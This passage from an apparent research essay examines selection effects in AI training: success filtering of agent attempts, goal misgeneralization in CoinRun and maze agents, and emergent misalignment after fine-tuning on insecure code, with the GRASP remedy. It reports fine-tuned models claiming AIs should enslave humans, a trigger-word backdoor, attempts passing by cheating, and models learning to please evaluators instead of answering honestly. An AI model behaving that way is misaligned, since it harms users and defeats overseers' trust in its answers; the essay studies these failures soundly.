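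*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exactly imitating successful attempts never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. If an agent uses two actions equally, and one succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, a round of filtering raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds approach the best policy that uses only actions the original agent sometimes tried. Filtering can't find an approach the agent never tried, which is another consequence of violating positivity.

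Luck is less of a problem here because the pass rate already averages over it. An action that passes only when the agent is lucky has a low pass rate, so it becomes less common relative to actions that pass more often. The gamble did so well under the higher cut-off because a return of at least 5 was a poor substitute for the real goal, a high average return.

Russo shows that a pass-or-fail label preserves the original goal if each attempt passes with a probability proportional to its return. In the first example, this rule would keep all 100 winning gambles and a fifth of the safe actions, raising the share of safe actions to 67% and the average payoff from 0.75 to 0.83. The lower cut-off did better in that example, but cut-offs aren't guaranteed to preserve the goal. In Russo's simulation with 100 actions, fairly high cut-offs beat the proportional rule, but very high ones made the policy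 worse by favouring actions with volatile results.

The guarantee also depends on a fixed definition of success. Some methods count every attempt as a success at whatever outcome it reached. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that imitating attempts relabelled this way does not necessarily improve a policy.

### Credit for easy tasks

An agent's training set usually combines many tasks, some much easier than others. Suppose an agent sometimes tries to fix a bug without first reproducing it. It skips this step in 80% of its attempts at easy tasks and 20% at hard ones. Skipping lowers the pass rate from 95% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 10% on hard ones.

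| Tasks | Attempts that skip the step | Of these, pass | Attempts that include it | Of these, pass | Share skipping, all attempts | Share skipping, passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 720 | 200 | 190 | 80% | 79% |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 800 | 160 | 20% | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 350 | 50% | 68% |

Filtering makes skipping slightly rarer among easy tasks and much rarer among hard ones, as Russo's result predicts, but skipping becomes more common in the pooled data. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both how often the agent skips and how likely it is to pass, and filtering raised the share of easy tasks from 50% to 83%.

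A model that can tell easy tasks from hard ones could still learn the right lesson. One that can't would skip the step 68% of the time and pass about 52% of an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, compared with 54% if it had copied all the attempts. This doesn't contradict Russo's proof, which assumes that the model can distinguish every situation the original agent could.

Real tasks differ at least this much in difficulty. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a mathematics model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in one dataset and almost never solved another 18%. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a set of worked solutions that other researchers had created by rejection sampling. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original collection, but the filtered set included fewer than half of them, and only 10.5% of its solutions were for problems at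 that level.

Finishing sooner may not help agents succeed, even if their successful attempts are shorter. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents' failed attempts were 12–82% longer than their successful ones. Task difficulty may explain this difference, since *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 agents it examined took longer on harder tasks. It also found that the relationship between length and success reversed when it compared attempts at the same task rather than attempts across tasks.

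One remedy is to limit how many successes each task can contribute. If every task in the example contributed the same number, chosen at random, 45% of the selected attempts would skip the step, below the original 50%. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used a cap of two per task, which did slightly better than keeping every success and made training faster. The paper also chose the attempts with the fewest rounds, which adds a selection on length. A cap doesn't help with tasks that the agent never solved.

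### Does filtering for success work in practice?

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for filtering. It fine-tuned the language model GLM-4.6 on the model's own attempts at programming tasks. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before fine-tuning. Training on unfiltered attempts reduced it to 0.205, while training on filtered attempts raised it to 0.421. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the unfiltered attempts reduced the score from 0.608 to 0.090.

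So the filter mainly prevented damage. The small gain over the original model came from one benchmark of scientific programming, and without that benchmark the filtered model's average would have been slightly lower than the original's. GLM-4.6 compared each attempt with a human programmer's solution, and the filter kept attempts that scored at least 0.8, without testing whether the code worked.

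In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) found much more value in failures. They labelled the steps of 20 attempts by hand and judged that at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes. They then trained a weaker model on a stronger model's attempts. In one version, a third model marked harmful steps in the failed attempts. These steps stayed in the weaker model's context, but it was not trained to produce them.

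| Training data | Problems solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| Both, without learning the marked steps in failures | 32.2% |

Training on failures alone gave the model most of the improvement. What it learned from them, such as how to search a codebase or edit a file, did not depend on whether the attempts passed the tests. The third model, which marked the harmful steps, caught only 28% of those in the attempts labelled by hand. It also marked 4.1% of the steps in successful attempts as harmful. Ordinary filtering teaches a model to imitate those steps too, because it treats every step of a successful attempt as good.

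The two experiments probably got different results from training on failed attempts because the attempts came from different sources. A model that solves 7% of problems can learn a lot from a stronger model's failed attempts. GLM-4.6 already solved 61% and was trained on its own attempts, so it had less to learn from the failed ones. The experiments also differ in other ways, which may help explain the results.

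Training a model on its own attempts can still make it worse, even when the data is filtered to keep only successes. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, a model trained on 491 successes from stronger models solved 15.3% of the problems in a smaller version of SWE-bench. When the researchers added 868 of the fine-tuned model's own successes to the training data, the figure fell to 8.7%. Russo's guarantee covers exact imitation and leaves out most of the errors that come from limited data and imperfect training.

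Other comparisons are also mixed. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) got its best research agent by keeping only attempts that beat a baseline. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), removing failures raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 on data from harder tasks but only from 56.0 to 56.4 on other data. The reported margins on these scores are two to three points. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), filtering by results improved the agent in 8 of 12 settings and filtering by behaviour improved it in 7, but filtering by results gave a lower overall score (26.13 against 30.66).

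Some developers now check both the result and the steps of an attempt, partly because an attempt can pass by luck or by cheating. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps an attempt only if its result is correct and a model scores its intermediate steps highly enough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) has a model review each complete attempt without seeing the task's hidden tests.

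Removing failures can also remove examples of recovery. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) lists failed installations and abandoned repairs among the things agents need to see to learn diagnosis. In *Terminal-World* (2026), training only on successes hurt performance more than using a smaller dataset did. Training the model to avoid whole failed attempts was worse still, as we might expect if most steps in those attempts were sound.

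## Is goal misgeneralization a selection effect?

An agent can learn a proxy goal even if nobody filters its attempts and every reward is correct. Whether to call this a selection effect depends on whether the situations it trained in were selected from a larger set.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dealt with the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

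The agents also picked up many coins by accident, so the raw score is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment, and their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

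When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and those agents went on to collect it wherever it was.

This kind of variation was less effective in a maze where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in a larger area around the corner, still used location as a guide unless the area was quite large.

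Finding out what the CoinRun agents had learned also took some work. The training method uses an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, although they had trained on the same levels with the same rewards.

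### Stopping the episode early

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues created a proxy goal just by keeping training episodes short. An agent moves around a grid, earning a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields are therefore useful only while there are monsters.

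The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters by step 25, but this one kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It had earned points for apples and never for shields, so the rewards gave it no reason to value shields in themselves, but it had hardly ever been in a world without monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

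In the test, the short-episode agent collected somewhat fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, so its goal lay between the intended one and the proxy.

### When a proxy goal is good enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a proxy goal can survive training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. For example, if the proxy is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than a chosen amount C below the best possible score on the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

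Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so let ε be the shortfall we allow in training. If α ≤ ε, some policy pursues the proxy everywhere and still counts as near-optimal. If a share β of the levels in deployment is distinguishing, this policy's average score there will be more than β × C below the best possible.

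For example, if 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training process with a tolerance of 0.02 could produce this mouse. If 90% of the mazes it meets later have the cheese away from the corner and C is 0.5, it will lose more than 0.45 on average.

The theorem proves only that this can happen. A policy that always goes to the cheese is also within the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two an agent will learn. An agent isn't necessarily safe once α exceeds ε. If the mouse lost only half a point in each distinguishing maze, it would stay within the tolerance until 4% of the mazes were distinguishing. Generating more levels from the same mix wouldn't help, because α would stay the same.

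### Searching for levels where the agent fails

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to judge the agent by its largest regret in any level instead of its average score. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's own score. Minimax regret training aims to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The mouse that always runs to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret could be 1 in a maze where it never gets to the cheese, and the largest regret doesn't depend on how rare that maze is.

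The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any later mix of the same levels. The developers don't need to know what the proxy is, but they must be able to train in the distinguishing levels once they find them, and the reward must be correct there.

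Minimizing regret also works better than maximizing the worst score. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them. A search for the lowest scores would keep choosing those mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. A search for high regret would skip them because their regret is zero.

In practice, a second program has to find the high-regret levels. The researchers compared two ways of doing this with ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three tasks.

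| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese, usually in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find the cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys, usually with few keys and many chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that did well at the proxy goal and badly at the true one. In the corner task, every regret-based method still worked when α was 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they computed by solving each maze with a separate algorithm.

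Most developers wouldn't have such an algorithm. Without it, the methods estimated the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent had achieved there. In the task with keys and chests, the distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests. The agent seldom reached a high score in them by chance, so the estimates were probably too low, which made the regret look small. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training because it had more freedom to fill its store with the wrong levels.

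The other failures happened when distinguishing levels were very rare. A method that replays levels can't replay one it has never drawn, and in the main tests ACCEL's changes to levels never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In tests that allowed such changes, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels.

### Predicting what an agent will prefer

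In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent learns when several fit its training. They trained agents to find an object in small mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, and it stayed the same throughout a stage of training, so an agent could succeed by looking for the colour, the shape or both. Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on one object each and 96 trained on one object and then another.

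Each agent then played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects, some of which had a colour or shape it had never seen. Training had not determined which object the agent should choose, but its choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

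This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had also trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It shows that an agent's choices are consistent enough for us to say it has preferences, but not that anyone could have predicted those preferences from its training.

The preferences did depend on training in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the balance varied. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

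To predict preferences from training history, Brown and Young built a small model of how they develop:

1. Every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two.
2. Each stage of training raises the value of its goal object towards a fixed target. Features that the network picks up easily take a larger share of the increase, and some of it spills over to other features.
3. The values at the end of one stage are the starting values for the next.
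4. The values of the two objects in a test maze determine how likely the agent is to reach each of them, or neither.

The table illustrates this with a simplified calculation that ignores spillover and assumes that all values start at 0 and that each stage raises its goal's value to 1. The model's fitted strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and 4.5 for red.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
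|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red ring | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

An agent that has trained on a red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.34 for red rings. It has less left to learn, so "ring" ends up at 0.38 instead of 0.58. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This agent would still choose a red cross over a red ring, even though it trained on the ring last.

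The full model has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. The model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 79.0% of pairs, or 87.7% when the test also counted episodes in which the agent reached neither. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training scored 71.7% on the first test. Brown and Young had fitted the model to the same agents they tested it on, but its average error was only about 1% higher for training histories they had held out. They used one network design and trained each agent only once, so the strengths in the table may not apply to other networks.

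### The case for calling it selection

We can treat the training levels as a subset selected from a larger collection. Suppose there are 1,000 CoinRun levels, each with ten places where the coin is equally likely to be, one of them at the end of the level. The table counts places, so each level contributes ten.

| Levels | End, coin | End, no coin | Elsewhere, coin | Elsewhere, no coin | Odds ratio |
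|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 8,100 | 1 |
| Only the 100 with the coin at the end | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | Infinite |
| 1,000 levels, of which 2% have the coin placed at random | 982 | 18 | 18 | 8,982 | About 27,000 |

Being at the end of a level does not predict a coin in the full collection, but it predicts one perfectly in the kept levels, because whether a level is kept depends jointly on the coin and the position. This selection rule also violates positivity, as did the curator's rule of keeping only typical animal photographs.

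In the cheese maze, goal misgeneralization is almost literally a selection effect. The original game puts the cheese in a random place, and Langosco and colleagues changed it so that the cheese was always in the corner. They could have produced the same kind of training set by discarding every maze with the cheese elsewhere. The 25-step episodes also select the data, much like a medical study that stops following its patients after a month and so has hardly any data on those who have recovered.

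The last row of the table shows why the odds ratio alone can mislead. With 2% random levels, the association between the end of the level and the coin is still very strong, yet Langosco and colleagues found that agents behaved much better. One possible reason is that an agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward for that level. It also keeps playing until it dies or runs out of time, so the random levels may take up more than 2% of its experience. The share of distinguishing levels is a better guide here than the odds ratio because it is tied to how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy.

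### The case against

CoinRun fits the description less well than the maze does. The game always puts the coin at the end by default, and researchers had to modify it to put the coin anywhere else, so the training levels weren't selected from a larger collection. The agents misgeneralized much as they did in the maze, so it doesn't seem to matter whether the missing levels ever existed.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that there were always plenty of trees, and chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. Its early experience lacked situations with few trees because it wasn't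 yet skilled enough to cause them, not because a curator had removed them.

If we define the larger collection as all the situations in which the agent will eventually have to act, then "selection" is another name for dataset shift. There would also be no keep rates to estimate until we knew what those situations were.

Selection bias also makes some estimate wrong, and it is hard to find a wrong estimate in these experiments. In the invented hospital, the share of people with B on the wards differed from the share in the town, so using one to estimate the other would give the wrong answer. In CoinRun, touching the coin earns 10 points in every level, both before and after the coin is moved. If we used the training levels to list the reward for every complete situation and action, the list would have gaps but no errors, which makes this a case of covariate shift.

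One estimate does change, namely how often reaching the end of the level brings a reward. This happened every time in training but would happen in only one level in ten in the imagined collection. An agent gets this estimate wrong only if it tracks its location and ignores the coin, so the bias depends on which parts of the situation the agent has learned to use.

An agent that learns from its own actions can still pick up spurious correlations. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that such agents might seem immune because they are in effect running experiments. But if the items that users click on always come with clickbait wording in training, a recommendation system may still learn to rely on the wording, because its experiments never separate the items from the wording.

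A proxy can also arise even when no episodes are removed from the data. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze that begins with a green or purple signal and ends with a green and a purple goal. The agent has to reach the goal that matches the signal. Once it has learned a separate route for each colour, it can forget the signal, because its location identifies the right goal. When the researchers added ice that made agents slip from one route to the other, the agents could no longer choose correctly. The signal influenced where the agent went, so its association with location was causal rather than a result of selection. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, and contrast it with experiments in which the designers build the correlation into the levels.

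### Too little information to fix the goal

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Several goals often explain the same behaviour, and distinguishing them requires data from new situations. Shah and colleagues similarly describe the feedback in their experiments as underspecified, not incorrect.

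They illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights for a user called Alice. She likes cheap flights, dislikes night flights and strongly dislikes stopovers. The assistant has seen her choose twice, and both times she took a non-stop night flight over a cheaper one with a stopover. It looks for weights on cost, night and stops that would explain both choices. Her true weights (−1, −3 and −5) explain them, but so do 1, 2 and −5, which would make the assistant seek out expensive night flights. Alice's choices reflected her real preferences, and nobody had hidden any of them from the assistant. Two choices were too few to determine three weights, and even a hundred more of the same kind would not have been enough.

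A very small amount of the right information can be enough to identify the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues, whose company sells a method for this problem, let their agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins but gave it no rewards there. Their algorithm produced two candidate goals, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of test levels. The figure rose to 71.7% if a person looked at a picture representing each goal and picked the right one, a choice that supplies a single bit of information missing from the 100,000 training levels.

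Sometimes developers can't provide feedback that distinguishes the intended goal from an unintended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an AI that answers questions about things its developers can't observe. The developers want it to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give the answer that a human evaluator would mark as correct. As long as the evaluators make no mistakes, both policies give the same answers and earn the same reward. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect.

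A case that distinguishes the goal from the proxy here would be one in which the evaluators are wrong, so they would reward the wrong answer. This problem is worse than the missing coins, because adding the missing cases to training would teach the agent the proxy. It also violates minimax regret training's assumption that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels.

### What still needs a theory of learning

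Positivity is the part of selection theory that carries over to agents. A developer can list the combinations of properties that occur in the training levels and see which proxies fit all of them. For CoinRun, this list would have shown that "get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training levels equally well, that more levels of the same kind would never separate them, and that moving the coin would. This check works whether somebody discarded the missing levels or nobody ever made them. The collider adds little here, since we can see the association directly in the training levels.

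Positivity can't be used to predict which goal an agent will learn when several fit the training data. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, choosing colour over shape. Brown and Young's agents usually chose shape over colour. In both experiments the colour and shape of the goal had always gone together in training, so the gap in the data was the same, although the objects and networks were different. The actor and critic in CoinRun are a clearer case, because they learned different proxies from the same levels within one network.

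We may not be able to identify the training data that produced a goal-like preference. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk through a grid to a goal square. The grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected keys they didn't need, after training in levels with twice as many chests as keys. We know those levels made keys valuable, but we can only guess which parts of GPT-OSS-20B's huge body of training text led it towards the key.

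How many exceptions an agent needs also depends on how it learns. Random coins in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, while ordinary training needed about 10% in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tasks and about 1% in the other. The tolerance ε doesn't explain these differences, because it summarizes how well a particular network, training method and length of training do on a particular task, and nobody can measure it beforehand. Training for much longer made agents slightly more robust in the task with the dish. Suau (2025) found in *Breaking Habits* that agents form fewer habits like the one in the two-colour maze if training uses the advantage function, which measures an action's value relative to what is usual in that situation.

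Brown and Young's experiments come closest to separating the two kinds of theory. An agent that trains on a red cross and then a red ring has seen the same kinds of levels as one that trains on them in the opposite order. Positivity and the selection odds ratio are identical for both, but the agents can end up with quite different preferences. Across all the agents, though, order mattered less than this suggests. When the researchers removed the effect of stage order from their model, its accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.6%. Restricting the model so that training on one feature could not affect the value of another lowered its accuracy more, to 75.3%.

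## Can carefully filtered fine-tuning data still teach unwanted behaviour?

Fine-tuning can teach a language model unwanted behaviour even though a fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, few enough for a developer to check each one and remove the bad ones. Models have learned to give violent advice from training on programming exercises, and have learned to cheat from training on solutions that were all honest. Selection bias explains less of this than we might expect.

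### The same code with a different request

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the response contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

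In their most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it explicitly, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on secure code, or models trained to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its responses.

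The code was the same in both sets, so a filter that looked only at the responses could not have told them apart. But a reader would explain the code differently in each set. A security flaw can come from a user's request or from an assistant that means harm, so it is a collider, like hospital admission. Once we know that the user asked for the flaw, we don't need to assume that the assistant meant harm.

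Suppose one assistant in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious assistants put a flaw in 80% of their code while other assistants do so by mistake in 2%. After one unrequested flawed response, the chance that the assistant is malicious is 4%. After two it is 62%, and after three it is 98%. If the user asked for a flaw each time, any assistant would supply one, so the chance stays at 0.1%. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but the example shows why thousands of flaws could be strong evidence about the assistant, but only if users hadn't asked for them.

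### A common cause of the task and the persona

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, start their explanation with the data's curators, who had instructed a language model to hide subtle flaws in code, as a malicious programmer would. The curators' intent shaped both the task in each example (writing insecure code) and the persona, the character that seems to be responding.

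```
task ←── curator's intent ──→ persona
```

In their account, a language model can adopt many personas, and its response to a prompt is a mixture over them:

P(response | prompt) = Σ P(response | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt),

where the sum runs over all personas. Before fine-tuning, the last factor depends on the context, so a child's question makes a teacher's voice likely. Since every fine-tuning example has the same persona, training raises the probability of that persona for prompts of every kind, including those about history or personal problems.

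This is confounding rather than selection on a collider, because nobody collected insecure code from both well-meaning and malicious programmers and then discarded the well-meaning programmers' code. But that process could have produced the same 6,000 examples, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which causal diagram is right.

The selection odds ratio doesn't help here either. All the examples fall into one of the four cells, insecure code with a malicious persona. The other three are empty, so the odds ratio in the data is zero divided by zero. A positivity check would at least show the gap, but only if the developer had listed "persona" as a property, which few would have thought to do before anyone had discovered emergent misalignment.

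The causal account also needs some adjustment to fit the control. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the control as changing the curator's intent from malicious to educational. But Betley and colleagues reused the code and changed the requests, so a model has to infer the malicious persona from the code and the request together.

The persona also doesn't spread evenly to all prompts. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked models to answer in the form of Python code, as in the training data. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers in this format. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. So the persona's probability can depend on whether a prompt shares features with the training examples, and ordinary test questions may miss the persona.

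### Finding the persona in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use their account to design a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know what the unwanted persona is. It works with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. We can break such a correction into simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. The method, called GRASP, has three stages:

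1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each corrected layer, find the largest part of the correction and record its input and output patterns.
3. Discard the correction and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, subtract from the update whatever would change the weights along the recorded patterns.

The last stage prevents the model from relying on these patterns more than it did before, but doesn't delete what it had already learned about them. Earlier methods remove a concept from the model's internal activity altogether, which can hurt performance on the task if the model has a legitimate use for the concept.

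The method depends on the persona, rather than the task, making up the largest part of the correction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions under which this holds. First, the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example. Second, the task is complex, so its push is spread over many directions. For example, code can be insecure because it allows database attacks, uses weak encryption or contains passwords. Third, the persona is unlikely under the original model, so its push is much stronger than the task's.

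Let a be the average strength of the persona's push, m the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. The match between the recorded patterns and the persona's true ones, where 1 is perfect, is then at least

1 − 2m / (a√r) − noise.

If the persona's push is five times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 before noise. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task is spread over only four directions, the guaranteed minimum is zero. More examples reduce the noise but not the middle term.

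The third assumption is the hardest to check beforehand. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a malicious persona is especially surprising because safety training has just suppressed it. Safety training can't be necessary for emergent misalignment itself, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which has had no such training. When the assumption fails, as it might for the educational version of the code, the theorem gives no guarantee, and a developer who applied the method anyway could block the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the recorded patterns to judge whether they represent something worth removing.

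### How well does blocking the persona work?

The first test used insecure code and a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The table compares GRASP with a version of it that found the direction from labelled examples of good and bad responses, and with the more effective of two earlier methods that remove a concept from the model's activity.

| Method | Misaligned, all responses | Misaligned, coherent responses only | Insecure code on the coding task |
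|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Removing a labelled concept | not reported | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Blocking a labelled direction, two passes | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The last column measures how well the model learned the narrow task of writing insecure code, so a high figure counts as success here, even though this behaviour would be undesirable in a product. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time. GRASP therefore kept nearly all of what fine-tuning had taught about the task and removed the misalignment. This is good evidence that the task and the misalignment are separable in the weights, because if the largest part of the correction had carried the task, blocking it would have sharply reduced the rate of insecure code.

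The second test used 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gave subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly tone. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers on other subjects in 2.7% of its coherent responses, and GRASP reduced this to 0.5%. Each test had 800 responses, so these rates represent roughly 20 answers and roughly four. The model imitated the medical advice equally well with either method. Removing the persona from the model's activity after training lowered the rate to 0.3%, but the model then refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions and imitated the medical advice much less closely.

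The third dataset comes closest to ordinary curation, because people wrote the text and the researchers filtered it. From 16,358 Reddit documents about personal finance, they kept all 2,385 that a language model had classified as right-leaning and added 1,022 neutral ones. They asked the fine-tuned model about healthcare, immigration, gun control and similar topics. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), its average score rose from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

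Unlike the insecure code case, this one involves selection. The filter admitted only documents that were about finance and did not lean left, so across the model's whole training history, finance is now more strongly associated with right-leaning text than it was before. But the drift on immigration and gun control extended beyond finance, which this association alone would not predict. As with the insecure code, the model seems to have acquired a general tendency from a property that most of the examples shared.

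Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that GRASP also improved the financial content of the model's advice, raising its score from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 5. The model had scored 1.69 before it was fine-tuned on Reddit posts, so GRASP reversed about a quarter of the decline caused by fine-tuning.

In the medical and political tests, the largest part of the correction was on average more than twice the size of the next, and the remaining parts shrank gradually. The theory predicts this pattern if one persona dominates, but a shared writing style could produce the same gap. The Reddit posts, for example, have a casual tone as well as a political slant, and blocking both might explain why the advice improved.

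### Cheating learned from honest solutions

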